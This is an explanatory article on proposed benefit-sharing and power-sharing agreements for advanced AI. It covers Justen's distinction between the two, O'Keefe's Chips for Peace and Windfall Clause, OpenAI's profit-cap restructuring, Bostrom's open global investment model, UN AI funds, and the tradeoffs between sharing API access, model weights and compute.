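# Benefit-sharing and power-sharing agreements for advanced AI

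## What sharing agreements are and what they are for

In a sharing agreement for advanced AI, a state or company that leads in the technology promises others part of what it gains. The promise may cover money, use of the most capable models (frontier AI), military protection, or a say in what developers build next. Some proposals treat sharing as aid, while others treat it as compensation for recipients that accept safety rules or agree not to build certain systems. So far, such agreements exist mostly as proposals by governance researchers, though governments spent much of 2026 arguing over parts of them.

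The proposals respond to the fact that few countries build frontier AI. In January 2025, frontier developers were mainly in the United States and China, and companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

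### Weights, access and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes them as the parameters that encode a system's "core intelligence". Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Chinese laboratories now supply the default open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, while the leading American laboratories do not release even their older models this way.

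Those American companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, a channel through which a customer's software sends a request to a model on the provider's computers and receives an answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the weights as staying in the United States while cloud services carry the model's capabilities around the world. The provider can monitor requests, refuse some of them, or end the service. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a joint project of allied states, considers a halfway arrangement in which a licensed organisation in each member state would receive the trained model and sell API access locally. The weights would then cross a border, though the public there still could not download them.

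Compute means the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run a model. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and a projection of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. Single companies also control key steps in making the chips, as the Dutch firm ASML does with lithography machines, so a state with money may still be unable to buy the compute it wants.

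### Where benefits turn into power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen (2024) uses "benefit-sharing" for gains from AI that a leading state might pass on without significantly changing the balance of power between itself and the recipient. If the gains strengthen the recipient enough to change that balance, he calls it "power-sharing". His examples of power-sharing are the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, and a veto over key decisions about developing or deploying frontier AI.

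Whether an agreement counts as benefit-sharing or power-sharing depends on its effect on relative power, which the kind of good shared only partly determines. Justen calls the line fuzzy. Money is his standard example of a benefit, but he concedes that a very lucrative and irrevocable payment starts to look like power-sharing. If the provider cannot take back an enormous sum, the recipient state can spend it on chips, engineers or weapons, and no longer needs the provider's goodwill. A fixed share of the American AI industry's profits, paid every year to one rival, might shift the balance of power, whereas the $100 million that the United States pledged in 2024 for AI capacity in developing countries does not.

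Other goods can also fall between benefit-sharing and power-sharing. A place in an ethics working group transfers control if it comes with a binding vote, but is otherwise a courtesy. Open weights share both benefits and power, because a developer in a poor country who downloads and adapts a model also becomes one more actor with influence over how AI develops. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the two effects under one heading for this reason.

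Justen doubts that a government could secure enough cooperation by offering only benefits, though it might prefer to. If the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development, China could reasonably fear that once it gave up its programme, the United States would keep the technology and the promised benefits would stop. A share of actual power might address that fear in a way that subsidies would not.

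### Two ways of sorting the offers

Justen sorts what the US government could offer into four groups. Financial and resource benefits include aid, energy, infrastructure, insurance and stakes in AI investment funds. Frontier AI benefits are mainly monitored access to advanced models, which might be narrow or at least a generation behind the best. National security benefits include protection in a war, counter-terrorism support and technology that favours the defender, such as better defences against biological weapons. "Seats at the table" let other states take part in testing models, safety research, or decisions about development and deployment. A few offers fit none of these groups, such as a promise to refrain from certain surveillance or trade practices.

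GovAI's classification follows the stages of AI production. Dennis and colleagues distinguish sharing resources (compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. Proceeds and access match Justen's first two groups fairly well. Resources fall across both, since he counts compute as a frontier AI benefit and education as a financial one. Security and seats have no category of their own in the GovAI scheme. The two lists differ because they serve different purposes. GovAI asks how the gains from AI could reach people who would otherwise miss them, while Justen asks what the US government could offer in a negotiation, which includes military guarantees that don't depend on AI.

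### Why anyone would share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for sharing, one of which is growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the gains from AI may go first to rich countries and owners of capital. Automation could also erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) adds a moral argument that people who build a technology are owed a fair return, but that this still leaves room for free or subsidised access to it.

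One objection to sharing agreements is that markets might spread AI's benefits without them. Dennis and colleagues take this seriously, citing evidence from the start of 2025 that prices for using models were falling and that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama 2. The US government's 2026 restrictions on American companies' best models weaken the objection for the most advanced AI, though cheaper models continue to spread. Even cheap models don't help the roughly one-third of people who lack reliable internet access.

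The second motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. Access alone may undermine this capacity, because a country that builds its public services on a foreign model depends on the model's provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider that suddenly withdrew promised benefits could leave the recipient more vulnerable than before. Conditions such as a ban on developing competing models would have a similar effect. Compute and training for local engineers serve this motive better than access alone.

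The remaining motive is bargaining between states. Every state may gain if all follow common safety standards, but each may gain more by ignoring them. Making access depend on compliance gives states more reason to follow the standards. A promise to share can also make losing an AI race less damaging, and so make racing less attractive. Justen imagines two such bargains. In one, shared benefits draw states into a coalition for safe development. In the other, sharing secures the American lead, so that the leading project can slow down and test its systems. His precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which American aid rebuilt Western Europe after 1945 and won the United States allies and markets.

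These agreements can backfire by encouraging faster development. Justen notes that a state that expects payment for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, so that it has a slowdown to offer. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which tempts the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Rivalry between states is also a motive for sharing. In June 2026, China offered cheap or free models and invited all countries into a new AI cooperation organisation, while the G7 leaders discussed access to American models for "trusted partners" (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*). One purpose of that access was stronger cyber defence against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. This motive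 conflicts with the aim of keeping recipients independent, because a state that wants allies shares in order to gain influence over the recipient.

### One complete exchange: Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) contains the fullest sketch of such a bargain. It is modeled on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group open to most states willing to commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and non-proliferation.

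For example, a member in the Global South with few data centres of its own would pass laws requiring any frontier system that a company develops or deploys on its territory to meet common standards against catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It would monitor large compute providers so that nobody could train a frontier system unnoticed. It would also join the other members in keeping high-risk systems from non-members, through export controls on chips and security rules that protect model weights from theft.

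The United States and other members that host the industry take on the same duties, but must also pay into programmes that spread the gains from frontier AI, because they gain most from it by default. O'Keefe wants the recipients to choose the form of support: subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training, or cash. This support compensates the recipients for the burden of regulation and makes membership worthwhile for them.

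O'Keefe sets no timetable, but the duties imply an order. Regulation and export controls must be in force before dangerous systems appear, and developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it. Some benefits could start at once, but the large ones depend on profits and models that do not exist yet. A recipient would therefore show restraint early and receive much of its reward later.

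Inspectors from a central organisation would check compliance, members would review each other, and the most influential states would add their own intelligence and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. That penalty is serious because, by O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. A small recipient would lose almost everything, but the United States would keep its developers and cloud companies, and would suffer mainly if Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands acted together against it.

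O'Keefe worries more that a recipient will leave the agreement and take the shared compute and weights with it. The agreement must therefore strengthen recipients and still survive if they leave, and he offers no design that does both. The nuclear precedent gives some support to this worry, since Justen observes that Atoms for Peace may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. The scheme would also be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

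Parts of the restrictive half now exist. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. They pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The sharing half is less developed. When the European Union joined the wider American initiative, Pax Silica, in June, the United States was restricting Europe's access to frontier models.

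*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety", with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of its three pillars. This makes restraint part of sharing itself, whereas O'Keefe treats it as a separate commitment that sharing helps to secure.

### What the recipient can see and what the provider can take back

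How much a recipient must trust the provider depends on what it receives. Justen names two relevant properties, tangibility (whether a state can tell that it has received the benefit) and revocability (whether the provider can easily take it back). His examples are cash, API access and a place under the American nuclear umbrella, but the same tests apply to other goods.

| Benefit | Can the recipient tell that it has it? | Can the provider take it back? |
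|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | Hardly, after payment |
| API access | Yes, though it may miss a quiet drop in quality | At any time |
| Copy of model weights | Yes, once it runs the model | No |
| Nuclear umbrella | Not with certainty before a crisis | Yes, by declining to act |
| Advisory seat | The seat, yes; real influence, less so | Usually |

Intangible and revocable benefits require the most trust. A provider has good reason to prefer revocable benefits such as API access, because it can cut them off if the recipient breaks the deal. But it can cut them off just as easily after the recipient has done its part. Sharing model weights removes that risk for the recipient, but the provider can't take the weights back if the recipient breaks the deal. Much of the difficulty in designing these agreements comes from this tradeoff. The difficulty grows if the provider is approaching a decisive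 strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals.

### Promising what companies own

Governments would sign most of these agreements, but companies own most of what would be shared. Firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic own the leading American models, and private firms own most of the data centres that run them. To keep its promises, the US government would first have to buy these goods, tax the companies or compel them to share. Justen concedes that the government may have little more than higher tax revenue to share unless it forms a close partnership with the developers. O'Keefe's plan nonetheless works best with private developers, because he expects states to regulate companies more strictly than their own military projects.

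Blocking access is much easier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Two weeks later, Reddie reports, the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls at the end of June but kept the power to withdraw access, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report. In November the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), extended the same kind of control to compute with a rule on remote use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

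A foreign government that wants access therefore has to satisfy both the developer and the US government. After the June order, the European Commission sought access to Mythos in talks with Anthropic, while an EU delegation in the United States discussed a wider technology dialogue. Even if Anthropic agreed, Washington could still forbid delivery. The rules are also hard to know in advance. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so it was unclear whether the framework bars companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

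One response is to make companies themselves parties to agreements. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint declaration on AI safety called the "Paris call". The companies accepted some independent testing and agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

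## Sharing money and ownership

Money is easier to transfer than the other things that companies own and governments might promise. A government can tax a developer's profits without interfering with its models, and a developer can pay without giving a rival anything that helps to build a model. It is harder to agree on an amount before anyone knows how large the gains will be, and to make the provider pay once the gains are large.

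The forms of payment differ mainly in who bears that uncertainty. A cash grant stays the same no matter how profitable AI becomes. A state that accepted $1 billion a year for its restraint would have made a bad deal if the industry's profits grew a hundredfold. Foreign aid has the same weakness, and donor governments can also cut it in any annual budget. A share of profits grows with the provider's income but yields nothing if the provider reports no profit. Equity, meaning shares in the company, gives the holder a claim on its future value and sometimes a vote. An international fund can collect money in any of these forms and decide who receives it.

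*Democratising AI* (2023) also defends such transfers as compensation, arguing that generative models draw economic value from training data that people produced over centuries and that those people deserve some return on it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed scheme for sharing profits. A firm signs a contract to donate part of any enormous profits it might earn from AI, and does so while such profits are still remote. OpenAI, which employed O'Keefe, helped fund the work.

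The signatory could in principle be a state, a university or a group of researchers, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies, which lead AI development and whose directors owe legal duties to shareholders. The other party is a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open, but they want it to spend well, be accountable for its decisions, and give the people it serves some voice, for instance by letting them elect some of the decision-makers.

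The contract takes effect at signing, but what the firm owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product (GWP). GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. This matters because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy. The schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The last column applies the schedule to a firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP.

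| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits in this bracket | Payment by a firm earning 2% of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of GWP |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Nothing |

A firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product (GWP) pays 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of its profits. If GWP were $120 trillion, the firm would earn $2.4 trillion and donate about $251 billion. The rate jumps when profits reach 1% of GWP, but the total owed rises smoothly, so the firm always keeps more by earning more.

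O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration, and they found no firm in history whose profits would have reached the 20% bracket. In their figures for 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco passed the first threshold, while Apple's profits were about 0.06% of GWP. World output has since grown to very roughly $120 trillion, which puts that threshold near $120 billion. Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia now appear to earn more than this before tax. The sums due would still be small, since a firm with profits of $150 billion would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the threshold, or $300 million. O'Keefe and colleagues want small payments at this stage to give the distributor practice and because a firm that has already paid would find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

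### Why a firm would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to gain goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection from hostile governments. Their precedent for such protection is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that earned so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

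These advantages cost a firm little if a windfall is improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they put gross world product at $268 trillion. Under the schedule, the firm would owe about $488 billion a year, and they assume these payments continue forever. Discounting the payments at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives a present cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

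The result depends heavily on when the firm signs. If the same firm saw a 10% chance of the same payments, starting in ten years, the same method would give a present cost of about $170 billion, which is probably more than any goodwill would be worth. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall becomes less likely to sign.

Delay also weakens the legal case for the clause. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows directors to give away reasonable amounts of company money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, just as they would judge stock options by their value when granted. Directors who waited until a windfall looked likely could no longer describe the expected cost as small.

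*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that a firm might also gain from signing because its competitors become more careful. The paper uses a model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each firm's speed is its capability minus the effort it spends on safety, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how bad a firm considers losing to a rival, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. A firm with a small lead and high enmity therefore takes more risk.

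The clause reduces effective enmity because the loser gets some value from the good causes the winner supports. If the winner pledges a share *t* of the prize, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*), where *d* is how bad firms consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner chooses safety of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If each firm pledges half the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. On a scale where a safe and undivided victory is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, even though it gives away half the prize, and the loser's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23.

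That gain requires firms to care about what the donations buy. If they considered the donations worthless (*d* = 1), the multiplier would be 1 and the clause would not make anyone more careful. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind a firm only if all its competitors sign, so that nobody suffers for joining early, but then a single refusal, say by a Chinese laboratory, would keep it from taking effect. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw during the race after learning who is ahead, but the model assumes that the winner pays once the race ends.

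### Who controls the donations

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* disputes that the clause would calm a race. In an ordinary company, most profits belong to outside shareholders, and the managers may own a few percent. If the clause diverts a large part of the profits to good causes and the managers choose the causes, their personal influence grows, which makes winning the race more attractive to the people who decide how fast to move.

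One reply is to pay the money into a trust outside the firm's control, which is close to the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Another is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Either would answer most of the objection, but O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign. This concession is also risky under the race model, because Bova and colleagues assume that winners and losers value the donations equally, and a losing firm has little reason to value causes that its rival picked.

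Investors might also prefer firms that have not signed, since those firms can promise them the whole windfall. The more responsible firms would then find it harder to raise capital. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that signatories meet the obligation in shares, so that they could still sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on profits. A firm could create the donated shares at signing, when they are worth little, and place them in escrow with a trustee. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that if perverse incentives prove unavoidable, the project may not be worth pursuing.

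### Avoiding payment

A signatory that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It might assign profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends first, or sell its AI business to a firm that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group, and that company law forbids dividends that ignore a binding debt. They add that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid at least what the business would be worth without the clause.

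Reinvestment seems to be a more serious problem. AI developers spend heavily on data centres and research, and a firm can keep its reported profits low for years while its value rises. O'Keefe and colleagues consider tying payments to market value instead of profits, because managers cannot lower market value without angering shareholders. A firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

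No contractual wording helps much if the firm refuses to pay. A company that earns over 1% of world output could outspend any distributor in court, or corrupt the officials who enforce the judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a jurisdiction with strong courts, making the firm pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. In an earlier and shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) admit that the clause alone "probably cannot solve" deliberate defiance.

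Governments could tax the windfall instead. They have more power to collect money than a charity, and voters can hold them to account for how they spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept these advantages and do not intend the clause to prevent taxation. Their main argument for a private contract is that the money can go to people in any country, while a national tax would mostly benefit citizens of the state that hosts the firm, perhaps through a national fund or dividend. A contract also needs the consent of only a few companies. But if the host state taxes the windfall heavily, less remains for foreigners, and the clause does not prevent this.

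### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to making such a promise in practice. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm to attract investors, whose returns it capped. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their original stake. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity. The Windfall Clause instead takes a rising percentage of a firm's profits.

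The company later set out to replace this structure. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general reviewed the transaction for more than a year and issued a statement of no objection to a revised version in October 2025.

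Under the final terms, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by the board's chair, Taylor (2025). The shares were 26% of the company at the closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Share sales since then would have reduced that percentage unless the Foundation also received new shares. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone.

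To illustrate what the public gave up, suppose, as a simplification, that the caps for all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion and that the nonprofit received only what exceeded that amount.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

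The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes just a very large company, and much worse if it earns the kind of windfall the cap was designed for. The warrant would recover some of the difference. Taylor defends the exchange on the grounds that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources before OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most work. The Foundation has announced $25 billion in grants for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Under the old terms, such sums might have come decades later or never. Investors might also have refused to finance the company's growth under a cap, in which case the public lost a large share of profits that OpenAI would never have made.

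The case is still discouraging for anyone who relies on promises about distant profits. OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' profits long before it limited anyone's returns. Investors could negotiate the change for themselves. Microsoft received 27% of the company and, as Fortune (2025) reported, kept its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI is verified, whichever comes first. The intended beneficiaries, everyone else in the world, had no contract and no part in the negotiations. They depended on a state official who could enforce the law on charities, and her office did secure the nonprofit's continued control. That control has a weakness, because at the closing all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board and so had to look after the interests of both.

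### Owning part of the developer

Outsiders who own shares before the windfall can benefit from it without relying on donations. Bostrom (2025) builds a governance model on this idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more corporations would develop AGI within rules set by a government, investors from all over the world could buy shares, and the host state would reduce the risk of expropriation (seizure of the investors' property). The model would also include stronger corporate governance and further international agreements. Bostrom describes it as "basically the status quo", or more precisely as something that present arrangements imperfectly approximate, and he does not claim great confidence in it.

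A share entitles its holder to part of any dividend and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. The holder can usually sell it at any time. Most shares also carry votes on directors and major decisions, although founders often keep special shares that outvote the rest. A small foreign holding is therefore benefit-sharing in Justen's sense, while a large block of voting shares could be power-sharing. O'Keefe and colleagues would give their distributors only non-voting shares, partly for legal reasons.

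Ownership has two advantages over a pledge. Courts and markets have dealt with shares for centuries, so nobody has to rely on an untested institution. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports this robustness as one of Bostrom's main arguments. Ownership also takes effect before any windfall. If a rival government's pension fund holds shares in the leading developer, losing the race would hurt that government less, and in the race model this lowers enmity just as a windfall pledge would. The effect would be slight with a 1% holding but could be considerable with 20%.

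Bostrom's model would let individuals and foreign governments anywhere buy shares, but poor states have little to invest and their poorest citizens have nothing. For them to own shares, someone would have to give shares away, which again raises the question of why a company or a rich state would do so.

Foreign shareholders also remain exposed to the state that hosts the company, which can tax away much of their income without taking their shares. Suppose a foreign pension fund owns 1% of an American developer that makes a profit of $1 trillion. After federal corporate tax at the present rate of 21%, the fund's share of the profit is $7.9 billion. If a special 60% tax on AI profits replaced the 21% tax, that share would fall to $4 billion. If the company then paid this out as a dividend and the United States withheld 30%, its standard rate for foreign investors without a treaty or exemption,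 the fund would receive $2.8 billion.

The US government could go further and bar foreigners from voting their shares, order them to sell, freeze their accounts, or nationalise the company. American law requires compensation for property that the government takes, but the two sides would argue over the price, and a tax requires no compensation. Foreign owners are safest when the government can't hurt them without hurting its own citizens. A high corporate tax, for example, would also hurt American pension savers, who vote. The wide international shareholding that Bostrom wants gives little protection against measures aimed only at foreigners, such as a levy on dividends paid abroad.

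### What international funds have raised

Small payments to many countries are difficult to arrange one by one, but an international fund could pool them. The United Nations has pursued this idea since 2024, when member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. The request, in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, referred to a UN advisory body's proposal for a Global Fund on AI.

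The UN Secretary-General's options for funding AI capacity building draw on development finance. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists bonds that raise money now against donors' future pledges, debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity, joint financing with development banks, and contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges. All of these are voluntary, so donors can stop contributing, and none ties contributions to the profits of AI companies.

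In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund, which he said was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is about $4 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, and slightly more than 1% of what the Windfall Clause would take in one year from a firm earning 2% of GWP. No donor is known to have paid into the fund by late 2026.

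An existing UN fund gives some idea of how much voluntary contributions raise. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which began in 2023, had total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Its donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation. The fund also pays for open-source software and digital public services, and its AI work consists mostly of support for UN governance bodies, such as travel for delegates from developing countries. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million for AI capacity, more than eleven times the fund's total.

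The shortfall exists despite interest among recipients. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, closing the AI gap between countries was a recurring theme, and the co-chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it.

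## Sharing access to models and computing power

A country can use AI without being able to build it. A hospital in Ghana, for example, could send requests to a model hosted in Virginia even if nobody in Ghana had the chips to train one. Access to computing power would let Ghanaians train or adapt models themselves, but only if the country also had enough engineers and suitable data. A provider can share model access, computing power or both, but it can attach so many limits that the recipient gets little of the value.

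### The provider's choices

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists most of the available limits. For example, an American provider could offer a foreign health ministry a narrow model that only reads X-rays. The provider could test it thoroughly and would give away little else, but the ministry would get no help with budgets or software. Narrow models are not always safe, since one that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin.

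The provider could also hold back its newest models. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations old, which could still be better than anything sold publicly if ordinary customers had no access to frontier models. The value of this offer depends on what the ministry can download for free. Suppose the provider releases a new generation every four months, and the best open-weight model is six months behind the newest. A model one generation old would then be two months ahead of the open-weight model, but a model two generations old would be two months behind it, so the ministry would have no reason to accept the older one.

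Filters let a provider share a strong model while blocking its most dangerous uses. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and goes only to selected partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check for harmful cybersecurity requests and answers. If they block a request, an older model answers it and the user receives a notice. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which most affects users who do legitimate security work.

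The provider can monitor use in real time, audit it occasionally, or do little monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. A ministry might object to this more than a company would, because an American firm would hold a record of government officials' work. But Justen would treat unmonitored access to the most powerful models as power-sharing.

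A provider can also limit how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once. One copy can help an official draft a report, while 100,000 copies might do the work of a large research institute. These limits allow the first use and prevent the second.

| What the provider offers | What the recipient gains | What the provider keeps | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Help with one kind of task | General capabilities | Only if it hosts the model |
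| Older generation | Most everyday uses | Its lead at the frontier | Only if it hosts the model |
| Filtered access | A strong model without its riskiest uses | The dangerous capabilities | At any time |
| Monitored access | Perhaps a stronger model than it would otherwise get | A record of use | At any time |
| Slowed access | Ordinary use by staff | Automated work on a large scale | At any time |
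| API access | Use without buying chips | The weights | At any time |
| Model weights | Private and lasting use, and freedom to adapt | Its staff, compute and later models | No |
| Rented compute | Capacity to train or run its own models | The hardware | At any time |
| Delivered chips | Lasting capacity | Control over further supplies | Hardly, though export law may restrict later use |

### API access or weights

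Filters, monitoring and rate limits work reliably only while the model stays on the provider's computers. A recipient with the weights can run the model without the filters and without anyone recording the requests. Before handing over a model, the provider can train it to refuse dangerous tasks, but the recipient can usually undo much of that with a modest amount of further training.

Even a recipient that intends to follow the rules can have the weights stolen. Suppose a provider gives copies to 20 governments, and each has a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 33% in the first year and 87% over five years. Anyone who obtained a stolen copy could then use the model's dangerous capabilities, and the provider could not stop them.

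API access avoids this problem because the provider can withdraw it, but this means the recipient can suddenly lose the benefit. The strongest models offer recipients the most, but their weights are also the most dangerous to share. Sharing the weights of an older, weaker model adds little danger if criminals can already download something equally capable. A provider could therefore combine API access to its newest model with the weights of an older one, so that the recipient would still have a model to run if the provider cut off API access.

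### Sharing compute instead

Sharing compute gives recipients more flexibility than sharing a finished model, because they can use it to train a model, adapt an existing one or run whichever they prefer. Dennis and colleagues propose two ways to share it. States could build a common pool, as European states did for particle physics at CERN, and admit users by agreed criteria. Governments, charities or companies could also subsidise chips or rented capacity for developers in poorer countries.

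Renting computing power lets the recipient avoid a large purchase and increase or reduce its use as its needs change. Skilled developers can rent direct access to the hardware, while others can rent a platform with ready-made tools and concentrate on their application. The provider can end either arrangement, much as it can end API access. The provider could also let the recipient run existing models but not train new ones, a restriction Justen considers realistic for American providers. Chips with built-in limits might eventually enforce this restriction.

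Compute is of limited value to a country without engineers. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. They also find that public compute programmes, such as those in the United States, Britain and the EU, are mostly in rich countries.

### American rules on chips

The US government has done much more to restrict compute than to share it. In October 2022 it limited exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the limits to more chips, Middle Eastern countries, and the foreign operations of Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

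The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided the world into three tiers and capped chip sales to many countries. It also introduced controls on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule split European allies between tiers, with western European countries in the first and much of eastern Europe in the second, according to AI Frontiers' guest commentary *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

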